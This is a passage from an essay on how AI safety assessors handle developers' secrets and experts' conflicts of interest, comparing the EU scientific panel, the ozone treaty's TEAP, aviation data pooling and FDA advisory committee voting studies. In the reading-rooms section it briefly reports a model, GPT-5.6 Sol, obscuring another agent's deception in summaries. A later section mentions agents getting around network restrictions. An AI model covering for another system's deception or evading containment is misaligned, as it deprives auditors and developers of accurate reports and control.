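The choice TEAP proposed is fair when the owner of a secret also has to prove a case. A government that withheld its growers' costs would have weakened its own application, so it had a reason to release them. A developer whose model is under assessment usually has the opposite incentive, because withholding evidence that the model is dangerous makes the report milder. TEAP's rule would therefore suit AI only where a developer needed a favourable finding, for example to launch a model. Elsewhere, the assessors would at least have to tell readers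 that the company had chosen to withhold the evidence.

### Reading rooms and remote tests

A company can also show outsiders its information without letting them take it away. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that only some members of an audit team read the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. It points out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit if developers commissioned more audits. The comparison is still a good one, because few AI documents are more sensitive than the accounts of a company about to be sold.

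Reading rooms work well for policies, incident reports and interviews. They work less well for large collections of data, because a team that can work only on site, for a few days, has to decide quickly what to read. If the team uses the company's computers, the company may be able to see which files the team opened. That could discourage an evaluator from following up a suspicion about a particular manager.

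Testers don't need a copy of the model itself. They can send it questions over the internet and record the answers while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Most outside evaluators work this way, and according to Brundage and colleagues, most of them get only the access an ordinary customer has. Remote testing protects the developer very well, but the developer's computers receive every test question, so the testers have to trust the company not to keep the questions or train on them.

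A secure enclave can protect both the developer and the testers. It is a sealed part of a computer chip that runs a program while hiding its contents, even from the machine's owner. The developer loads its model in encrypted form, the testers load their questions, and each side gets only the results they agreed on beforehand. An enclave suits a fixed set of questions much better than an open-ended investigation, in which the testers don't know what they will want to look at next.

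Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting an AI model read material that is too sensitive to share and give the auditors a summary or analysis. This could save a lot of time, but the Hugging Face investigation is a reason for caution. The investigators could read the transcripts themselves, so they noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol had obscured an agent's deception, which auditors who saw only the summary could not have discovered.

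Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make these differences visible, and an auditor would state the level in the report. At the lowest level, the auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues regard the lowest level as the best of current practice and think the top two aren't feasible yet. An honest auditor today would therefore have to state in the report that the company could have misled them.

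### Pooled data: the example of aviation

Airlines collect a lot of data on near-accidents. Flight recorders show when a plane came in to land too fast, and pilots report their own mistakes. An airline has good reasons to keep this data from its rivals, the newspapers and the officials who can fine it. But combining the data across airlines makes it much more useful. For example, a hundred warnings that planes are too close to the ground in the same place suggest a badly designed route, even though one such warning may mean little.

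Since 2007, American airlines have been able to share safety data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry. The data goes to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government. MITRE's analysts work with data that doesn't identify the airline or crew, and combine it with information such as weather and air traffic records. An airline can compare its record with the average for the others, but it can't look up a particular competitor's. A board with members from the FAA and the industry oversees what the analysts study, and the programme's rules forbid using the data to punish anyone.

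AI developers could pool reports of safety incidents in the same way. A trusted organisation might notice, for instance, that agents at several companies had got around the same kind of network restriction, even though each company had treated its own case as an isolated failure.

But it is much harder to hide an AI developer's identity than an airline's, because there are so few AI developers. Suppose four developers report a total of 40 containment failures. A company that contributed ten of them knows that the other three had 30 between them. If two of the companies share their figures, they can work out the combined figure for the remaining two. Descriptions can also identify a company. Readers would know that an account of the Hugging Face breach was about OpenAI even if the company's name were removed.

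ASIAS analysts look for hazards that affect the whole industry, which they can do without naming an airline. Most AI assessors have to decide whether a particular model is safe, so they can't leave out who developed it. Pooling data is therefore a good way for developers to learn from each other's failures, but it can't replace an assessment of each company.

### Contracts and the right to redact

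Private evaluators protect proprietary information mainly through contracts. A non-disclosure agreement typically defines what is secret, who may see it and how long it must stay secret. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually negotiate separate terms for each evaluation, and that regulators and the public rarely see those terms. Readers of an evaluation report then can't tell whether the evaluators left a subject out because they found nothing or because they had agreed not to discuss it.

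People sometimes break confidentiality agreements. Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC Australia, signed several with the Australian Treasury while advising it on laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. He passed what he learned to colleagues, and the firm used it to market advice to companies that the laws would affect. Australia's Tax Practitioners Board cancelled his registration as a tax agent, and in 2023 the scandal led PwC to sell its Australian government consulting business for one dollar. A developer's employee who sits on an official panel could likewise be tempted to share government secrets with her company, for example if she learned which safety tests a regulator planned to require.

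For readers, the most important terms in a contract are usually those on publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a white paper from the research organisation GovAI, compares the terms that evaluators have worked under. METR didn't need any developer's approval to publish its *Frontier Risk Report*. In another engagement, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. That exception was valuable because it prevented OpenAI from hiding what it had allowed the evaluators to examine.

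Some contracts let the developer veto publication of the whole report. A veto may lead to more evaluations, because it makes inviting evaluators less risky for the company. But it also lets the developer suppress every unfavourable result, in which case the public learns only that a review took place.

A veto also makes the published reports misleading as a group, even if each one is accurate and excellent. Suppose evaluators carry out ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and developers block three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reports, of which one is critical. Readers will conclude that about 14% of reviews find serious problems, when the true figure is 40%.

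*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes terms under which the developer can redact only narrowly defined kinds of information and has a limited time to point out factual errors, while the evaluators keep control of the text. The two sides may still disagree about which findings belong in a public summary, which can cause delays. Publishing the supporting evidence as well would let readers check more of the work, but it would also give the two sides more to negotiate over. If a model is already on sale, a short report published now may be more useful than a full one published in six months.

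### When readers can't check the evidence

Even a narrow redaction can remove the evidence for a conclusion. If evaluators report that a developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are adequate but the supporting paragraph is redacted, readers have to trust the evaluators' judgment. This may be unavoidable when the paragraph describes how to defeat the safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or a redacted version of the report, and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Regulators' access matters most because a board can check whether the redactions hide something important, but has the same reasons as the company to keep quiet about it.

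The evaluators can also mark each redaction, give the reason for it and say whether the missing material affects their conclusions. This does almost no harm to a developer protecting a real secret, but it makes a bad result harder to hide, because the evaluators can tell readers that the missing material weakens a conclusion. For this to be useful, the contract has to let the evaluators write such a statement without the developer's approval.

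The EU has not settled what it will expect of developers on these points. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited proposals for an AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The AI Office asks on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and for how long. It also asks whether reports could show what the developer removed and whether this affects the conclusions. Both developers and evaluators will contribute to the workshop, and developers are likely to ask for broader grounds and longer delays.

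## How are conflicts of interest found and handled?

Readers who can't see the evidence for a conclusion will trust it less if someone who did see the evidence used to work for the company being assessed or hopes to work there soon.

A body can refuse to appoint people with conflicts of interest, or appoint them and recuse them from the work those conflicts affect. It can publish what they declare or show it only to a committee. Most bodies mix these methods. The EU's scientific panel relies more on refusing people and TEAP more on recusal, so the two can treat the same expert differently.

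### Exclusion: the EU's scientific panel

Article 10 of the European Commission's rules for the panel bans developers' employees and contractors. It does not mention former jobs or shares, and its only requirement concerning a member's family is that she declare their relevant circumstances.

The European Commission uses a form to find conflicts of interest. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to list their jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts from the previous five years, along with research support and seats on decision-making or scientific advisory boards. They also had to list patents, and any investment in a company with an interest in the panel's field if it was worth more than €10,000 or carried at least 5% of the votes. The Commission rejects applicants who submit an incomplete form.

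Commission officials decide whether a tie declared on the form counts as a conflict. They check the applicant's answers against public information, such as her publications, and judge whether an interest could compromise her independence or could reasonably appear to. If so, they can reject her or appoint her with restrictions, such as keeping her out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The call doesn't explain how they choose between these options, so officials could treat two applicants with identical shareholdings differently without breaking any rule.

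An alert needs 31 votes from the panel's 60 members, and the Commission's rules don't specify whether that number changes when a member has to abstain because of a conflict of interest. If it stays at 31, excluding a member has the same effect as a vote against the alert. With ten members excluded, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. The panel's rules of procedure have to cover voting, so they are the natural place to settle this.

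The European Commission publishes the 60 members' declarations in a single file with their biographies. But the call provides for publication only while a member serves, and the Commission takes steps to keep the forms out of search results. After a member leaves, someone who wants to check what shares that member owned when voting on an alert may need to have saved a copy.

The AI Office is mainly responsible for finding and handling conflicts of interest among the panel's experts. Article 68 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the office to set up procedures to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts. The experts therefore don't have to judge one another's conflicts, but the office that receives the panel's alerts helps decide which members are too conflicted to work on them.

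### Disclosure and recusal: TEAP

In 2012, the parties to the ozone treaty adopted conflict-of-interest guidelines for TEAP in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, which calls it essential to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. The parties still let chemical company employees join and lead the committees.

One of these people is Takeshi Eriguchi, who co-chairs the committee on medical uses and chemicals. His declaration of 16 January 2026 is on UNEP's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* page. He states that he is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes HCFCs and several of their replacements, and that AGC funds his participation. He also states that he owns no shares in any company with an interest in the work and has withheld nothing. He has to make a new declaration when this one expires at the end of the year.

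This is less than a page long and makes his position clear. It doesn't show whether he sits out any discussions, which is probably what AGC's competitors would most like to know.

What the forms show also depends on how members interpret the headings. Another co-chair, Jianjun Zhang, declares that he works voluntarily as a director for an association of China's fluorine industry, whose member companies make ozone-depleting substances. Yet he entered "None" under "Employment, consultancy, directorship or other positions", although TEAP's guidelines cover unpaid positions. He did not hide the tie, since both answers are in the same document, but anyone who checked only that heading would miss it.

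The guidelines, which UNEP publishes with TEAP's terms of reference, cover only the current interests of a member, her partner or a dependant. An interest that affects her objectivity counts as a conflict only if it impairs it "significantly", or appears to, which may allow people like Eriguchi to serve. Members must declare potential conflicts every year and report any material change within 30 days. The EU also requires updates when circumstances change, but not yearly declarations, so a member who forgets to report a new shareholding may get no reminder until her two-year term ends.

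TEAP can recuse a member from both the discussion and the decision on a defined area of work, recuse her from the decision only, or limit her role in some other way. Even a fully recused member can answer her colleagues' questions. A committee could therefore ask a manufacturer's chemist how a new solvent behaves at high temperatures, then send her out before deciding whether to endorse it.

If a member disagrees about a conflict, she and the co-chairs first try to settle the matter with help from an outside mediator or an advisory group of officers of the treaty's meetings. If that fails, the co-chairs can recuse an ordinary committee member, who can appeal to TEAP. Recusing a committee's co-chair or another member of TEAP takes a three-fourths vote of the other TEAP members. On a panel of 20, that means 15 of the other 19, so five members can block a recusal.

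The high threshold protects members from colleagues who want to silence a rival. But TEAP can dismiss a member with a two-thirds vote, or 14 of 20. It makes little sense that removing someone from the panel takes fewer votes than making her leave one discussion.

The guidelines handle confidential interests better. A member may refuse to disclose an interest if disclosure would harm national security or public safety, a court case, future intellectual property rights, or the confidentiality of commercial, government or industrial information. She must declare that she is withholding something, and she can't take part in any discussion or decision on related topics. This rule would suit AI well, because a consultant to a developer may have promised not to name her client. Its weakness is that her colleagues have to trust her about which topics are related, since they don't know what she is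 withholding.

TEAP doesn't count a strong opinion as a conflict. It expects members to have different perspectives and tries to balance them. By contrast, applicants to the EU panel have to declare any role in the past five years, paid or unpaid, in which they defended an opinion in the panel's field. Declaring these roles does little harm, but many AI researchers have publicly warned of catastrophe or dismissed the warnings, and a panel that disqualified them all would lose a lot of expertise for very little gain in impartiality.

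### Should the public see the declarations?

Other international bodies differ mainly in who can read what their experts declare. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a standing committee reviews individuals' confidential disclosures.

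A public database lets outsiders do some of the checking. A journalist can compare an expert's disclosure form with company records or the acknowledgements in the expert's papers, and can search for everyone with ties to the same company. If only a committee sees the forms, the checking is limited by its members' time and curiosity. But people may tell a committee things they would never publish, such as a job offer their current employer doesn't know about.

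For AI, public declarations are the better default. The field is small, so members of a confidential committee would often be reading the forms of friends or former colleagues. An expert could still give the most personal details to a committee in private, as long as she noted this on her public form.

### One expert under two sets of rules

Suppose an engineer left her job at an AI developer eight months ago. She still owns €200,000 of its shares, which she can't easily sell because the company isn't listed on a stock exchange. Her husband works for the cloud company that rents the developer its computers. She applies to the EU panel and to a hypothetical AI panel that uses TEAP's guidelines.

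| Her situation | EU panel | Panel using TEAP's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Former job | No ban after she leaves; must declare jobs from the past five years | Could join even while employed there; unclear whether she must declare a job that has ended |
| Shares | Must declare; no duty to sell | Must declare, whatever they are worth; no duty to sell |
| Husband's job | Must declare if it could seem to undermine her independence | Must declare |
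| Who decides | Commission officials | Co-chairs, or three quarters of the main panel |
| Possible result | Rejection, or limits on her meetings, drafting, discussions and votes | Recusal from a defined area of work |

Whether her former job disqualifies her depends on when she left it. Article 10 applies during the term of office, but the call also required applicants to be independent when they applied. In the first round, applications closed on 14 September 2025 and the appointments came on 1 June 2026. If she had left eight months before the appointments, she would still have been an employee on the closing date, and the Commission would have had to reject her.

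TEAP's guidelines are vaguer about past interests. They don't apply to interests that have expired, no longer exist and "cannot reasonably affect current assessment". An assessor who left a company eight months ago probably still has close friends there and may have designed the system under discussion. That could easily affect her assessment, but the guidelines define a conflict as a current interest, and her job has ended.

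In the EU, the engineer's shares may also be a problem because employee shares are often subject to a contract with the developer that restricts when they can be sold. Article 10 bans only contracts that could affect a member's independence, and this one might. The call omits that qualification and rules out any contractual relationship with a provider. Read literally, it would exclude everyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription, so the Commission presumably reads it more loosely. Neither text specifies whether the engineer must declare her share agreement or whether it disqualifies her.

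The definitions of family differ too. The EU's covers spouses, registered partners, parents and children of any age, while TEAP's covers a "personal partner" and dependants. If the engineer lived with a boyfriend instead of a husband and hadn't registered the relationship, she would have to declare his job under TEAP's guidelines but not under the EU's family heading. The EU form also has a general question about anything else that could undermine her independence. If her mother ran the cloud company, the EU's family heading would cover it, but TEAP's definition probably wouldn't.

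If both panels accepted her, they would surely keep her away from any assessment of her former employer's models. They would also need to decide whether she could assess rivals' models, because her shares in that company may rise in value if she helps persuade a panel that a competitor's model is dangerous. TEAP's definition of a conflict of interest arguably covers this, because it includes giving any organisation an unfair advantage, but neither set of rules addresses competitors directly.

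Recusal is less useful for an AI panel than for TEAP. A TEAP member with an interest in fire extinguishers can contribute freely on inhalers. The EU panel concentrates on general-purpose models from a small number of developers, so someone with a large stake in one of them has an interest in most of the panel's work. The Commission could reasonably refuse to appoint her until she sold the shares. It would be fairer to state this condition in the call for applications than to let her find out after applying.

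### Interests that are common in AI

Many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI developers, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They would ban only lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They admit that someone could be lead auditor in name only while a subcontractor does the real work. Making the lead auditor sign the findings could help, as it has in financial auditing.

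They leave smaller stakes to later rules. For example, an expert may own a small share of a developer, or of a company that has invested in one, through an index fund. TEAP exempts general mutual funds when the expert has no control over which shares the funds buy, and AI bodies could do the same.

A job an expert hopes to get may influence her more than one she has left. TEAP treats a pending application as a current interest, but not the mere possibility of applying one day. Members of the EU panel must report changes in their circumstances, including upcoming activities. Neither rule clearly covers a researcher whose friend at a developer has told her she can have a job there whenever she wants, because she hasn't applied and has no start date to report.

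A compulsory waiting period would help, and Brundage and colleagues suggest one for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. The EU panel's ban ends with a member's term, so she could join a developer immediately afterwards, though she would still have to keep the panel's secrets. TEAP's code of conduct forbids former members from taking improper advantage of their old role, but sets no waiting period.

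Long waits for recent employees of developers would make it harder to find qualified assessors in such a small field. As an alternative, Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee work as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. Government institutes that recruit from developers could do something similar. For example, a new recruit could help design tests for all models but not interpret the results for her former employer's models.

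Free access to models and computing is harder to judge. The EU form covers it by requiring applicants to declare non-monetary support that they or their research organisation received. TEAP's examples of interests include grants and fellowships but not free goods. METR's free access to OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face investigation was a working tool rather than a gift, and METR disclosed it. A university laboratory that runs all its experiments on one company's computing credits is in a weaker position, because the company could stop its research by withdrawing them. Declarations would therefore be more useful if experts stated both what the credits were worth and how much of their work depended on them.

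Grants can come from a foundation whose donors own shares in a developer. The EU form covers research support from any organisation with an interest in the panel's field, including non-profits. TEAP members declare relevant research grants and whoever funds their participation. But an expert who names her funder satisfies both sets of rules even if the funder's own money is in Anthropic shares, which she may not know. Making every researcher investigate her funders' investments would be unreasonable, so the bodies' staff would have to do this, at least for the few foundations that pay for a lot of AI safety research.

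Another gap is that Article 10 bans a panel member from having certain contracts with a developer but doesn't mention her employer's contracts. Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Charlotte Stix, whom Brundage and colleagues listed at Apollo Research in January 2026, are both on the EU panel. METR and Apollo each signed an agreement with OpenAI in November. This is no reason to think either expert has behaved badly, and the panel would be weaker without people who have tested unreleased models. But if the panel discusses how well OpenAI works with outside evaluators, the Commission should treat these agreements as relevant interests.

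### When the evaluator depends on the company

An outside evaluator may depend on a developer for much of its income. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to avoid relying heavily on any one client, and note that other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI has so few large developers that these limits would be difficult to meet. If all its clients paid equal fees, an evaluator would need seven to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work.

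An evaluator's other work for a client can also create a conflict of interest. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen ended up checking arrangements it had helped to design. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a strict separation between auditing and consulting. In AI, an evaluator that helps a developer build a monitoring system shouldn't later certify that it works.

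An evaluator's fee shouldn't depend on the result. Even when it doesn't, the evaluator may be lenient with a client because it hopes for more work. An unpaid evaluator has a similar conflict because it needs access to the developer's next model. Declarations of interests help little in either case, since everyone already knows about these conflicts.

Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay evaluators, including levies on the industry, funds run by regulators, and payments from insurers. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both want an accurate estimate of the risk. An insurer wants accuracy about the losses it covers, but has much less reason to care about a disaster so large that it would pay for only a small part of the damage. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is little evidence on how well any of these methods works and don't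 recommend one.

### The UN panel's missing declarations

UN panel members must disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues objected in July that the panel's preliminary report included no individual declarations. The report named the panel's funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. According to the critics, it didn't state how much each gave, on what conditions, or how much was in kind. They stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

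The critics want the UN to publish full declarations of interest for all 40 members of the panel, along with the amounts and conditions of its funding. They also call for a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal, and for a balance of interests among the people writing each part of a report. They want governments to pay into a common pool so that no country's money can be linked to a particular piece of work. They would also separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which belongs to a UN office with its own policy mandate.

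The UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to Ahmed's article on the panel's donors. But readers can't learn from a general acknowledgement which members have conflicts or what work those members should stay out of.

The critics leave the declarations to governments and the UN Secretariat. The panel could act sooner, because its co-chairs and vice-chairs write its rules on conflicts and members can publish their own forms at any time. Publishing the forms would answer some simple questions, such as whether the founders on the panel still own stakes in their companies.

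The panel's members come from many countries, and in some of them publishing a family's wealth could endanger the family. The panel could address this concern by naming the companies in which members own shares but leaving out the amounts.

The critics followed their own advice by disclosing, beneath their article, that one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Their publisher adds that it has received money from the Omidyar Network, and the two disclosures together take up only a few lines.

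### An oversight board for auditors

Rules for individuals work poorly when nearly everyone in a field has ties to the same few companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit board to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after Enron and other accounting scandals. The AI board would set standards for auditors and inspect their audits, and it could fine them or take away their accreditation. Governments would have the final say on its standards.

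Many people who understand AI auditing are employed by developers or auditors, so the industry could capture the board too. The proposal therefore calls for "significant representation" on the board from outside both sectors. The board would also have several sources of funding, and more than one government could appoint and remove its members. The proposal doesn't define "significant", so insiders could still hold most seats. Requiring a majority of outsiders, with technical staff to help them, would be safer.

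The board's most useful tool would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. If the first auditor had been too lenient with a client, the second might find what the first had missed, even if nobody had declared a conflict. Repeating every audit would be expensive, but the board could repeat a small random sample, and auditors would know that any of their audits might be chosen.

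The record of financial auditing is only partly encouraging. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the American board's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors neglecting details or mechanically following checklists. An AI board with real powers would also need new laws, which could take years to pass.

### RAND's peer review

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, ranks ways to make AI systems more secure. Three of its 12 authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems for developers and governments. Two of the three co-founded the company and own shares in it. A fourth author, who worked on the paper while at RAND, co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

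These authors could profit if people followed the paper's advice. The paper ranks standards for top-level security testing as the second most cost-effective priority, and ways of auditing AI companies as the seventh most important. The rankings came from interviews and a workshop with experts, but Irregular's researchers helped design both. The paper discloses all this and admits its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services.

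RAND gave the peer reviewers the full disclosure statement before they started. The reviewers had no financial stake in any organisation that the recommendations could affect, and they had to disclose anything that could bias them. RAND then asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshop or scoring favoured the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

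This kind of review is better than a declaration alone, because the reviewers knew what to look for, while ordinary readers rarely have the time or knowledge to work out how an author's shares might have affected a ranking. The UN panel could review chapters that company employees help to write in the same way, without excluding anyone or changing its membership.

But RAND ran the review of a paper that several of its own staff had written, and reviewers can only investigate the conflicts that authors disclose. The disclosure statement discusses four authors in detail but doesn't discuss another, who works for Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company that could also benefit from more spending on AI security. The statement also doesn't include the reviewers' answers to the two questions. Publishing those answers, anonymously if the reviewers preferred, would show readers whether the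 reviewers thought Irregular's part in designing the workshop had affected the rankings.

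## What do other fields show about industry ties and panels' conclusions?

RAND's reviewers had to judge whether shares in one company had affected one ranking. Researchers who have hundreds of decisions to compare can check whether experts with ties to a company favour it more often than experts without them. The best evidence comes from committees that advise the US government on medicines, because their members vote in public.

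### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set out a demanding test for claims of regulatory capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a book they edited. Anyone alleging capture first has to explain what the public interest required, in enough detail for others to dispute it. She then has to show that decisions moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, she needs evidence that the industry tried to cause this shift and that its efforts could plausibly have succeeded.

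A panel's agreement with a company does not by itself show capture. If a drug works, an honest committee and the drug's maker will both want it approved. Financial ties aren't enough either. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) mentions a committee that considered the safety of the diabetes drug troglitazone when two committee members had significant ties to the manufacturer. The company withdrew the drug in 2000 after it caused liver failure in some patients. To call this capture, we would need to know how the two members voted, whether they swayed anyone else, and what the evidence showed at the time.

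Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. A weakly captured panel could therefore still be worth having.

### How the drug committees handle ties

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more than 30 advisory committees. Their members often vote on whether the agency should approve a drug, but the agency makes the final decision. Before each meeting, members declare their financial interests on a form, which FDA staff check for conflicts. Federal rules bar members from meetings that could affect their finances, but the FDA can grant a waiver if its need for a member's expertise outweighs the conflict.

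The FDA seldom excludes members from its advisory committee meetings. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, covers the 17 meetings on opioids between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA invited about 29 members to each meeting and recused members 15 times in total, about 3% of the invitations. It granted one waiver for a financial conflict, and in seven other cases it let members take part although their ties might have made them look partial.

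GAO found that outsiders can't tell how the FDA makes these decisions. A law required the agency to publish guidance on financial conflicts, but more than 13 years later the agency still hadn't finalised it.

The committees on opioids can also include an industry representative, who doesn't vote and doesn't have to follow the conflict-of-interest rules. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner said he would remove such representatives wherever the law allowed, but the law requires some committees to have a seat for the drug industry.

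### An invented vote

Suppose a committee of 12 votes 7 to 5 to approve a drug. Four members have consulted for its maker, and all four vote yes. Without them, the committee would have voted 5 to 3 against approval.

Removing four people's votes doesn't show how they would have voted without their ties. They might have voted yes anyway. We can roughly estimate how likely that is by assuming they would have voted like their eight colleagues, three of whom said yes. The chance that all four would vote yes is then (3/8)⁴, or about 2%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation if we look only at this meeting, but someone who searched 50 similar meetings would expect to find about one such result by chance.

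Ruling out luck doesn't show that money caused the votes. The four may know the disease better than their colleagues, and the company may have hired them for that reason.

The four members changed the outcome only because the vote was close. If the committee had voted 10 to 2, it would still have approved the drug by 6 to 2 without them. Excluding members defeats a drug only if it removes more yes votes than the drug's winning margin. Real committees often vote by wide margins and have fewer members with ties, so exclusions can change the count at many meetings without changing any recommendation.

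### What Lurie and colleagues found

Peter Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure practices. He and his colleagues read the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict. They could analyse votes from 76 of these meetings, and chose one yes-or-no question about a particular drug from each.

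They then removed everyone with a tie to the drug's maker or to a competitor. The vote became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, by a median of three votes, and more favourable at eight. The recommendation stayed the same at every meeting.

Simple arithmetic, rather than bias, could explain much of the contrast between 31 and eight. Up to half of the votes in these comparisons were unanimously in favour of the drug. Removing three members from a 12 to 0 vote reduces the margin to 9, even if their ties did not affect how they voted.

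Comparing members at the same meeting is a better method, because they all voted on the same question after hearing the same presentations. The comparison requires a divided committee and at least one member with a tie, which left 23 meetings. Members with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than their colleagues. Lurie and colleagues at one point describe this as a 10% greater chance that the whole meeting would favour the drug, which overstates the result because they had calculated the votes of members with ties, not the outcomes of meetings.

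The effect came from members with ties to competitors, who might have been expected to vote against a rival's product. The researchers checked this with a simulation much like the calculation for the invented vote. If these members had voted like their colleagues, they would have cast about 29.5 votes for the drugs, and almost certainly no more than 34.5. They actually cast 36. One explanation the researchers suggest is that people who work for any drug company tend to think well of the industry. In that case a tie is a sign of a member's general outlook, which wouldn't change if she had to give up one consulting contract.

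Members' ties to the makers themselves had no clear effect, but the researchers could check this in only 11 meetings. They call the overall association weak.

In 2005, just after the period studied, the committee reviewed three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without conflicts of interest. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

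The study also shows that disclosure rules can change what members disclose without much changing how many have conflicts. In January 2002 the FDA began asking for more detailed public disclosure at meetings about specific products. Members soon disclosed almost everything the new rules required, but the share with conflicts and the share the FDA recused hardly changed. The rules didn't require members to name the competitor they had worked for, and the proportion of conflicts for which they did so fell from 54% to 1%.

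### Ties to one company and ties to several

A later and much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It distinguished members who had ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors.

| Study and type of tie | Effect on voting for the drug | Uncertainty |
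|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues: the maker | Relative risk 0.74 | 95% interval 0.39 to 1.39 |
| Lurie and colleagues: a competitor | Relative risk 1.20 | 95% interval 1.12 to 1.28 |
| Lurie and colleagues: either | Relative risk 1.10 | 95% interval 1.03 to 1.17 |
| Pham-Kanter: the maker only | Odds ratio 1.49 | p = 0.03 |
| Pham-Kanter: the maker and its competitors | Odds ratio 1.16 | p = 0.48 |
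| Pham-Kanter: advisory board of the maker only | Odds ratio 4.97 | p = 0.005 |

A relative risk of 1.20 means that members with the tie were 20% more likely to vote yes. An odds ratio compares the odds of voting yes, so a ratio of 1.49 doesn't mean that members were 49% more likely to do so. Suppose 60% of members without ties vote for a drug. Their odds of voting yes are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives odds of about 2.2, which means that 69% of members with ties only to the maker would vote yes. This fits the researcher's own estimate of about ten percentage points in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. For members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone, the same calculation gives 88%.

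A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tie had no effect. The figure for advisory boards is hard to dismiss by that standard, although researchers who test many kinds of tie will find some striking results by chance. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* also found that members who owned shares only in the drug's maker, or gave paid talks only for it, were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who had received fees from both the maker and its competitors were less likely to support the drug than members with no ties.

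A possible explanation is that an expert who advises five companies depends less on any one of them, and the other four may benefit if she decides against it. The organisers of the ozone panels relied on a similar effect when they chose members whose interests conflicted with one another's.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks, though. An odds ratio of 1.16 with a p-value of 0.48 doesn't show that ties to several companies are harmless, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an odds ratio as large as 1.49. Lurie and colleagues also found that ties to competitors were associated with support for the drug, while Pham-Kanter found no bias among members with such ties. I would trust the larger study more, but neither is conclusive.

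The earlier research was mixed too. In 2009 the FDA commissioned a study from the consultancy ERG. The study drew on Lurie's data and, according to the Milbank Quarterly, found no statistically significant link between industry ties and votes.

### Cause and expertise

Companies choose their advisers, which is a problem for all these comparisons. A cardiologist who already admires a drug is more likely to get a seat on its maker's advisory board, and she would probably have voted for the drug without the seat. Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that the industry caused the shift, and a correlation between advisory board seats and votes doesn't show that.

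Members with ties may also know more than members without them. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper, accounts for this by using voting records to estimate each member's skill separately from her bias. This is useful because a committee could lose more by excluding a skilled expert with a slight bias than by keeping her.

Excluding people with industry ties can deprive a panel of expertise it needs. In 2005 an FDA committee met to consider whether muraglitazar, another diabetes drug, harmed the heart. According to Lurie and colleagues, no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. The committee backed the drug. The FDA then asked for more evidence about heart risks, and the makers abandoned the drug the following year. A cardiologist might not have changed the vote, but the committee should have had one when it was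 assessing heart risks. The Searle Civil Justice Institute notes that the qualifications that make experts attractive to the FDA often also create ties to drug companies.

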